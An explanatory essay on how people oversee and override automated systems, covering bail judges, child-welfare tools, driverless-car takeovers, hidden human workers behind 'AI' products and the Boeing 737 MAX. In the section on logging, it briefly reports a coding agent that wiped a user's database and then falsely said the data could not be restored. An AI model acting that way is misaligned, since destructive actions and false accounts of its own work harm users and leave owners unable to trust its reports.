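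Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, with a standard error of 14 points. These shares describe the group, and the data are too noisy to rank individual judges reliably. Still, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck doesn't explain the differences.

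The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, though a judge may have other good reasons to depart from a prediction. The results also held when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its social cost. The study is limited more by how little extra information the judges had. They usually decided from a written report before hearings that lasted under five minutes.

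### Child-welfare staff who resisted mistaken scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault gave the tool wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the staff had done.

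The tool labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a manager's approval. Staff investigated 66% of the reports with this label and a slightly lower share, 57%, of those labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgement, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

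Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and the faults came from errors in data that staff could look up themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore show that experienced people can notice when a tool's data are wrong, but not that they can tell when its score is wrong despite correct data, which is what most of the judges were trying to do.

A randomised trial in another US county comes closer to that question. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five social workers. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score predicting whether a child would end up in foster care, but could ignore it. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores.

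The law ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it would have done. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom staff investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been no worse off without a visit. Teams with the score still did slightly better than this best-case estimate, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the score helped staff, but weaker evidence that staff with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

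### Experiments on people working with AI

Laboratory experiments have produced results similar to the bail study's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's chatbots. On average, a person and an AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

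In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some coding errors are likely, but the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered an almost entirely different set of studies.

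An owner who compares supervised decisions with decisions people make without the system will therefore usually see an improvement, and may credit the supervisor for it. Comparing supervised decisions with those the system makes alone would show whether the supervisor helped. Most of these experiments measured people getting help with a task, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight itself relies largely on artificial checking tasks. Results in a particular workplace could be much better or worse than the average.

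Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. They did not assign that arrangement at random, so it may not have caused the better results. But the finding fits the child-welfare trial, in which the tool summarised a family's history and the staff concentrated on the new allegation.

### What good overriders do differently

Having more information than the system helps only if the supervisor knows which of it matters. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. Angelova and colleagues attribute their better results to *private information*, facts available to the judge but not the algorithm. When surveyed, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic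 factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

Reviewers should be judged by the quality of their overrides rather than by how often they disagree with a system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends looking at escalations, near misses and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

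Feedback is the second difference between settings where people learn to override well and settings where they don't. A bail judge hears about released defendants who offend again but never learns which detained defendants would have behaved. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. An insurer's supervisor similarly lacks feedback on overpayments. The insurer can provide it by rechecking a random sample of overrides in both directions and telling the supervisor how each one turned out.

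Incentives can push a supervisor toward leniency or severity. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice takes the blame if it goes badly, while following the advice offers some protection. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, which fits the idea that it reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. At an insurer that investigates every overpayment but no wrongful refusals, the same protection would encourage supervisors to let refusals stand.

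### Owners who overrule for commercial reasons

Owners also overrule their systems for reasons other than accuracy. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by selected users, including some of its business partners, extra human review before the company could remove them, and the posts could stay up in the meantime. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, concluded in 2022 that the programme appeared to serve business concerns more directly than the human-rights commitments Meta had cited.

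At the insurer, a manager might ask the supervisor to review every payout above £20,000 but no refusals. Each override could be defensible, and most might be right. But every wrongful refusal would stand, and customers would lose money through a review that looks like quality control. Comparing the direction and value of overrides with the errors found in a random recheck would reveal the imbalance. If half the system's errors are wrongful refusals and 95% of overrides cut payments, the supervisor is not simply correcting errors.

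Some commercial overrides are harmless. An insurer may pay a doubtful claim to keep a long-standing customer, because it is spending its own money. It should call this a goodwill payment, though, and not count it as a mistake by the system. A supervisor told to refuse a valid claim to meet a quarterly target can't treat the refusal as goodwill, and needs someone outside the claims department to refer the matter to.

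### Whether required review makes bad systems acceptable

Some critics think laws should stop relying on individual overrides. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents and found two faults. First, the policies assume that people can correct algorithms, but most of the evidence indicates that they can't do so reliably. Second, by promising a human check, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt systems that nobody should trust.

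Green's example of the second fault is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, telling judges to be careful did not improve it.

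Required review can also shift blame onto the person nearest the mistake. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators could have been more careful, but their superiors chose to give them a tool that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

Defenders of review can answer the first fault with the child-welfare studies. Staff in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, and the teams in the randomised trial did at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone, even on a generous estimate. Green knew of the Allegheny result and treated it as an exception. The trial is harder to dismiss because it randomised real cases and measured injuries to children. Defenders can also say that review has purposes other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski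 and Price, 2023) lists several, including keeping a process going when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the people affected and making someone accountable. A claimant who has lost a home may reasonably want a person to hear the case even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

This reply rebuts the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not the point about legitimacy. The successful cases had experienced staff with their own information, and a law that merely requires a human reviewer guarantees neither. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, publish evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before they start. Crootof and colleagues, arguing from the other side, reach a similar position. They urge regulators to address the whole arrangement of person and machine instead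 of carelessly adding a person to it. The child-welfare trial is the kind of evidence Green asks for, so defenders of review have little reason to resist his demand for it.

### Losing the skill to overrule

Supervisors who are good at overruling a system may lose that skill over time. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which demands more skill than routine work, but no longer gets to practice by doing the routine work. Green adds that owners usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

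The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this to current AI, suggesting that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It argues this point without measuring it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published measurements from four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. Still, the drop was large, and it happened within a few months among experienced doctors.

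The encouraging result from Allegheny County would also be less reassuring if supervisors lost their skills. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and they leave open whether later recruits would do as well. An owner who relies on that study to justify its own oversight should ask how many of its supervisors have ever done the job without an automated tool.

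The usual remedy is regular practice without the system, as pilots get when they fly without the autopilot. The insurer could have each supervisor decide 200 randomly chosen claims a year before seeing the system's answer. At four minutes per claim, this takes about 13 hours a year and measures the supervisor's accuracy to within about four percentage points. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the break-even false alarm rate in the earlier example drops from 7.3% to about 3.3%, and a supervisor with 5% false alarms now adds errors overall. New recruits need more practice because they are still learning the skill.

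### When to override, escalate or stop

Gaube and colleagues treat correcting an output, escalating a decision and halting a process as different kinds of intervention. A supervisor has to choose among them quickly, and the evidence supports a fairly simple rule for choosing.

A supervisor should overrule the system when they can name a relevant fact that it lacked or got wrong, such as the date of an accident, and they know what the right decision is. A feeling that a claim is odd is not a good reason unless rechecks show that the supervisor's hunches about such claims are usually right. If more than half of a supervisor's changes to one type of claim turn out to be mistakes, they should stop overruling the system on that type until they have better information.

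The threshold for overruling the system should move when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose missing a bleed does fifty times as much harm as an unnecessary second reading of a scan. If a second reading would find any bleed, the radiologist should order one whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 51, or about 2%, even though most such readings will find nothing.

A supervisor should escalate a decision when they suspect an error but don't have a better answer, when the decision would be hard to undo, or when someone has told them to override the system for a reason they couldn't give to the customer. They should hold the decision while a person with more time or information looks at it. If waiting is dangerous, as with a possible bleed, they should take the safer course first and escalate afterwards.

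A supervisor should stop the system when its errors share a cause, because correcting only the errors people notice leaves the rest in place. The Allegheny staff worked around many faulty scores one at a time, but only a repair could fix the scores they didn't question. A supervisor should also stop the system if it acts outside its permissions or produces serious errors faster than people can catch them.

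The owner should set a trigger in advance, so that a supervisor doesn't have to argue for a shutdown in the middle of a busy day. If the insurer's system normally gets 2% of claims wrong, a random recheck of 100 claims will find six or more errors less than 2% of the time. Six errors is therefore a reasonable point to pause automatic decisions and investigate. With weekly rechecks, this rule would cause a needless pause about once a year.

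Stopping a system also requires a fallback. The insurer needs about 667 hours of skilled work to decide a month's claims by hand. If it no longer has enough people for that, it should at least be able to hold non-urgent claims and send urgent ones to staff who can still decide them unaided. A supervisor cannot simply switch off the controls of a car or an aircraft, so the owner has to design a safe state for it to enter, such as being stopped at the roadside, and give the supervisor enough warning to take over.

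## Recording interventions so the system's own failures stay visible

When a supervisor corrects a wrong decision in time, other people don't see that the system made an error. At the first insurer, reviewers fix 180 of the system's 200 errors in 10,000 claims, so customers and the regulator see an error rate of 0.2%. A new finance director might conclude from that figure that the software is nearly always right and end the review. The software would be unchanged, but the next month customers and the regulator would see an error rate of 2%.

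Good reviewers look unnecessary to anyone who sees only the results, because the errors they fix don't appear there. If reviewers catch and correctly fix a share *d* of the system's errors, and make no mistakes of their own, outsiders see the system's error rate multiplied by (1 − *d*). Ending the review then multiplies the visible errors by 1 ÷ (1 − *d*), which is 2 if reviewers were catching 50% of errors, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

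The insurer can avoid this trap by keeping a record of corrections. If rechecks confirm that 180 of the month's changes corrected real errors, and a planted-error test gives a detection rate of 90%, the system made about 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 errors. This estimate depends on how accurately the test measures the detection rate. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 79% to 96%, and the system could have made from about 188 to 229 errors. Even 188 is more than nine times the number outsiders see.

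The record also helps the insurer decide where to cut review. If 150 of the 200 errors fall among 2,000 storm-damage claims, the other 8,000 claims contain only 50. Ending review of those 8,000 would let through 45 more wrong decisions a month but free about four-fifths of the reviewers' time, some of which they could spend on storm damage. The insurer can't weigh the extra errors against the time saved without knowing where the corrections occur.

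Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that products sold as autonomous usually depend on hidden human correction. People keep fixing the system's mistakes, often on short contracts and without the authority to repair the cause, and the system gets the credit for the resulting reliability. Medsker and Virmani don't measure how common this is, and companies rarely publish the figures needed to do so.

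### Replaying takeovers

Corrected insurance claims are fairly easy to interpret, because the system has already given its answer and a colleague can check it. A takeover in a self-driving car is harder to interpret, because it cuts the system off before it has finished. If a test car covers 100,000 miles without a crash and its safety driver takes over 50 times, the car and driver together were safe over that distance, but the car alone might have crashed anywhere from zero to 50 times.

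Engineers can narrow this down by replaying each takeover in a simulator. Using the car's recorded sensor data and planned path, they run a simulated copy with the same software from a few seconds before the takeover, with no human to intervene. The simulated traffic follows the recorded movements at first, but has to react once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one. The engineers note whether the simulated car hits anything, at what speed, and whether it breaks a traffic rule.

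If four of the 50 replays end in a collision, the best estimate is that the car alone would have crashed about four times in 100,000 miles. If none do, the best estimate is zero, but that distance is too short to rule out a rate of about three crashes per 100,000 miles (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would crash about every three years.

In 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, reported 47 collisions and other contacts over more than six million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven with a trained person on board. Only 18 of the contacts happened on the road. The other 29 happened in simulations of what the car would have done if the person had not taken over, so a record of real collisions alone would have left out most of the 47.

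The result of a replay depends on how engineers assume other people would react. A simulated cyclist who always swerves in time makes the car look safe, so engineers should run each takeover many times with quicker and slower reactions and report the range of results. The owner usually builds the simulator and would like a reassuring answer, so there is good reason to let an outside examiner rerun some cases. Replaying takeovers also misses dangers that the safety driver didn't notice, so engineers need to search the rest of the drive for near misses.

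At least one regulator has been disappointed by counting takeovers without replaying them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to require companies to report every *disengagement*, meaning any switch out of autonomous mode during testing. It replaced that rule in regulations adopted on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026). The old reports included too many routine switches unrelated to safety, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. Depending on the permit, they must also report collisions, miles travelled and immobilised vehicles (Inside Global Tech).

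The department was right that the old count mixed trivial takeovers with serious ones, but under the new rule the company sorts them before the regulator sees any. If a driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company may treat this as a precaution and not report it, even if a replay would have ended in a collision. Requiring companies to report every takeover with its replay result would have dealt with the overcounting and kept such cases in the record.

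### Remote help for driverless cars

A car with no safety driver may still get help from staff in a distant office. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about this remote help to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published on 31 March 2026.

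Waymo has disclosed that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). With one agent for about every 43 cars, people can't be guiding the whole fleet continuously, but they could still be helping often. If a typical request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three for each car.

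Markey's office also asked about *latency*, the delay between the car and the person helping it. The table gives one-way delays in milliseconds, with a dash where the office's report has no figure.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 back | – |
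| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Delay probably matters much less when a stationary car needs advice than when someone is steering a car remotely. Tesla's missing delay figure is the most important one because Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

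The other companies say that their staff advise the car, which drives itself. Waymo's agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to the company in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), though a special US team can move a stopped car. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk.

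A company could give regulators confidential figures on how often its cars get help, broken down by type of help. This could address two reasonable arguments for keeping the figures private. The first is that competitors could use them to judge how mature the company's software is. Tesla has used a similar argument about confidential business information to keep its crash accounts secret. The second is that a single total could mislead the public, because a car that asks for help whenever it is unsure would look worse than one that guesses. In a letter asking the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote staff may be an important safety backup.

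An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why a record of remote help needs to include the advice as well as the outcome. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

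Markey's office suggests that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence or seen outdated images. The NTSB places the agent in Michigan, so overseas staffing, one of the office's main concerns, was not the cause. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely cause because the car was standing still. The office has better reason to doubt that cars will reject dangerous advice, since a car that sends a question because its software can't determine the answer has little basis for rejecting the reply.

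In January, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus, but a person sent it on and it passed the bus illegally. If the record contained only the outcome, readers would naturally blame the software. A month earlier, while NHTSA was looking into similar cases, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Anyone who judged that update by counting the buses that Waymos passed afterwards would wrongly count this case against it.

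### Tesla's redacted crash reports

NHTSA requires companies that run automated driving systems to report crashes, with a written account of each. Tesla was the only one to black out every account, marking them as confidential business information, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Readers couldn't tell what the accounts said, but they could at least see that Tesla had withheld them, whereas General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, gave regulators a false crash report in 2023.

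Tesla released all 17 accounts in May 2026. Most of the crashes were rear-endings and sideswipes by inattentive human drivers, so for about a year the company had been hiding evidence largely in its favour. It had argued that publication would cause it financial harm, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that two of the 17 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the operator who took over drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers.

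Later filings added three more crashes. In May, an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. In August, operators hit a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin, both at about walking pace or less. *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (UA.News) puts the total at five among 36 Tesla reports, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) still counted five on 24 November.

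Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but that is bound to be true because crash reports contain only crashes. Five collisions would be alarming in 50 remote rescues but a good record in 50,000, and Tesla doesn't publish the number of rescues. A successful rescue only adds a few more miles without a crash, which people will credit to the software. Similarly, Tesla's newer Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but that total alone doesn't show how well the software drives.

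Crashes under remote control were hard to find even in the crash reports. NHTSA's form has a field for who was operating the car, but Tesla did not enter "remote" there until the Houston crash. In earlier reports, Tesla left the field blank or listed someone in the vehicle, so a researcher searching that field would have found no remote-control crashes before May 2026.

### Automation rates that left out the staff

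Some owners have published automation rates that didn't count the people doing the work. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The company told investors that "non-intervention" rates were consistently above 95%, and in filings between October 2022 and May 2023 it said the product eliminated human order taking.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own system worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in countries including the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the customer. Workers entered every order in this version, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023.

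Presto got its figure by counting only interventions by restaurant staff. The figure has some use for a restaurant manager who wants to know how often employees can leave the headset alone, but it misleads an investor who wants to know whether Presto can add restaurants without hiring more people. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that its own technology averaged 85% even on this narrow definition. It had also quoted rates of 95% to 99% from restaurants that used another supplier's technology, without saying that the supplier had provided the figures or that Presto had not verified them.

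Several executives saw the problem. In October 2022, one warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. Another objected in January 2023 that people were processing all the orders while investors heard about the AI's accuracy. But nobody at Presto was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate, and the company corrected them only after learning of the SEC's investigation. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but, taking its poor finances into account, did not fine it.

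The case of nate, a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases with AI, is more serious and still unproven. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked its founder, Albert Saniger, in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% on the sites nate's customers used most. The SEC alleges that contract workers were then completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The company added simple bots that autumn, after closing a funding round of about $34 million.

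Federal prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case in April 2025, and Saniger pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, describes the case as the first prosecution over AI claims to head toward trial instead of a settlement. The court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that nate kept the record outsiders needed, a dashboard of its automation rate, but that Saniger restricted access to it and told staff the data were a trade secret. A log therefore needs readers who don't depend on the person it might embarrass. Trying the product was no substitute for seeing the data, because engineers allegedly stood by during demonstrations and workers had a list of investors whose orders they were to complete promptly. An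 investor would have learned more by placing a few dozen orders under names the company didn't know and comparing their times with the 10-second average that Saniger allegedly gave another investor.

Customers may trust a product less once they learn that hidden staff help run it, but investors and regulators are harmed even if every order arrives correctly. They are judging how well the system would work with more customers or fewer helpers, and both companies' figures hid how much the system depended on those helpers.

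### What to put in the log

A useful log has an entry for each intervention and a count of the work the system did in the same period. The table shows an entry for an invented insurance claim and another for the Waymo in Austin.

| Entry | Insurance claim | Waymo in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervened | Claims supervisor | Remote agent in Michigan |
| Who started it | Supervisor, unasked | Car, by asking a question |
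| Reason | System misread the accident date | Car unsure about the bus's signals |
| What the system would have done | Refused the claim | Unknown without a replay |
| What the person did | Approved the claim | Answered "No" |
| Outcome after a recheck | Correction was right | Advice was wrong, and the car passed the bus |
| System version | The one in use that day | Fifth generation |
| Amount of use | 10,000 claims that month | Miles driven that month |

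The first entry should cover everyone who helps, including contractors and staff in other countries. Presto's figure was wrong because it left most of them out. The log can identify individuals by a code, so that managers use it to study the system rather than to rank employees.

Intervention records are more useful if they show whether the system or the supervisor started the intervention. A request for help shows that the system detected its limits in that case. If a supervisor has to step in unasked, the system was wrong and gave no warning, and the same error would probably have gone through if the supervisor had been looking elsewhere.

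A short menu is better than a long form for recording why someone overrode the system, because a long form might discourage overrides. The options could be a factual error, a precaution, a customer's request and a commercial decision. The software can fill in nearly everything else. It should also compare what the system produced with what the customer received, and log every difference. Otherwise the record will miss edits such as a radiologist retyping one line of a report without pressing the override button.

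The insurer can easily record what the system would have done, as long as the software saves the original decision before anyone changes it. Many systems overwrite it. For a car, engineers have to replay the situation to find out what the system would have done. For an AI agent that writes and runs code, they can run the blocked command in a disposable copy of the customer's system and see what it would have destroyed.

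Medsker and Virmani recommend creating such logs when the action happens, in a form nobody can alter, because later explanations may be false. They cite a 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent wiped a user's database and then told the user that the data could not be restored, but the user recovered it by hand. An owner who asks such a system to describe its failures afterward may get an equally unreliable answer.

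The owner should record interventions as a rate, such as the number per 1,000 claims or 1,000 miles. Fifty takeovers in 10,000 miles is 100 times the rate of fifty in a million miles. The owner should also record rates for easy and hard work separately, because a company that moves its test cars from city streets to empty suburbs will see fewer takeovers per mile even if its software hasn't changed.

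With a log like this, the first insurer can report that the system got 2% of claims wrong, supervisors corrected 1.8%, and the remaining 0.2% went out wrong. A regulator who reads that will not mistake 0.2% for the system's own error rate.

### When fewer interventions are bad news

Interventions may become less frequent because the system is improving, as owners like to claim, or because supervisors have stopped paying attention. The table compares two ways the insurer's monthly corrections could fall by half.

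| | System's errors | Detection rate | Corrections | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| Next year, better system | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Next year, less watchful supervisors | 200 | 45% | 90 | 110 |

The log would show 90 corrections either way. To find out which happened, the insurer needs a planted-error test from the same months or a random recheck of decisions that supervisors approved. Rechecking 1,000 of those decisions would find about one error if the system had improved and about 11 if the supervisors had become less careful, a clear enough difference to act on.

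For test cars, the replays help answer the same question. If takeovers fall from 50 to 20 per 100,000 miles, but four replays end in a collision in both periods, the car is probably no safer and its drivers have just stopped making unnecessary takeovers. If the collisions in replay fall from four to none, that is encouraging, but with such small numbers it could easily be luck.

A rise in the number of interventions can be a good sign. Supervisors may have had better training, or the owner may have set the system to ask for help sooner. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, so an owner who saw only that interruptions had increased might think the tool had become worse.

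The count of interventions is least reliable when someone's pay or reputation depends on it. A safety driver whose manager wants fewer takeovers has a reason to wait another second before braking. A claims supervisor with a target for corrections may start changing decisions that were right. The owner should therefore not set a target for raising or lowering the number of interventions. It can reward supervisors for the share of planted errors they catch at an acceptable false alarm rate, and engineers for reducing the system's error rate, measured before anyone corrects its output.

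## Telling supervisors what the system does and where it fails

An intervention log shows the owner where a system fails, but the supervisor needs that knowledge while the system is running. The supervisor also needs to know what caused a failure, because the right response usually depends on the cause. When a claims system refuses ten valid claims in a morning, the supervisor can just correct them if a clerk mistyped the details, but should stop the system if last night's update reversed a rule.

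People diagnose faults with a *mental model*, their picture of a system's parts, what each one does and what would happen if it failed. They compare the symptoms they see with those each fault they know of would cause, pick the fault that fits best, and often test that diagnosis by changing something and watching the result.

Supervisors can trace a pattern of errors to its cause only if they know that the cause exists. Suppose the hospital's scan-reading tool has an undocumented function that analyses images at lower resolution when the server is busy, so it misses more bleeds on Monday mornings. An attentive radiologist notices the pattern and suspects the weekend scanner staff, the mix of patients or their own tiredness. They could investigate all three for months without discovering that the busy server was causing the extra misses.

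Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, new evidence can't raise the probability of a cause to which a supervisor has assigned zero probability. The rule multiplies that initial probability by how well the cause predicts the evidence, so the result is still zero. A sensible supervisor reserves some probability for "something I haven't been told about", but still won't know which switch to press.

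### What Boeing left out of the 737 MAX manuals

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is steeply raised, the engine casings add lift, which makes the control column easier to pull back than safety rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It acted when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

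Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, tight manoeuvres that airline pilots almost never fly. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. After these changes, one faulty sensor could set it off soon after take-off.

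Pilots had a procedure for a tail motor that runs continuously, but a faulty MCAS activation looked different. MCAS ran the motor for up to ten seconds, stopped if the pilot pressed the trim switches that also move the tail, and started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. Pulling back on the column, which interrupts nose-down trim on earlier 737s, didn't stop it.

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. In November Forkner discovered in a simulator that MCAS could also activate at low speed, and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots then kept the low-speed activation from the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation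 Group, which decides what training pilots need. The group's July 2017 report left MCAS out, and so did manuals and training for US airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the wider version because those officials were judging whether the aircraft was airworthy. The FAA's training group did not have this information.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. It also says that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed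 that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The report's five main factors include a culture of concealment and faulty assumptions about pilots who did not know MCAS existed, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a sensor that read the angle of attack about 21 degrees too high. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the nose kept dropping. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew used the cut-out switches to cut power to the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column or the switches.

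Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times while the first officer searched for a checklist that applied. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The shaking column suggested a stall, the disagreeing speeds suggested an instrument fault, and the dropping nose suggested a problem with the tail motor. A pilot who knew about MCAS could have traced all three to one bad sensor. The NTSB noted in 2019 that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond to unwanted MCAS activation, it simulated the tail movement but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would trigger. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals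 and training, the reliance on one sensor, the badly calibrated part and the incomplete report from the previous flight.

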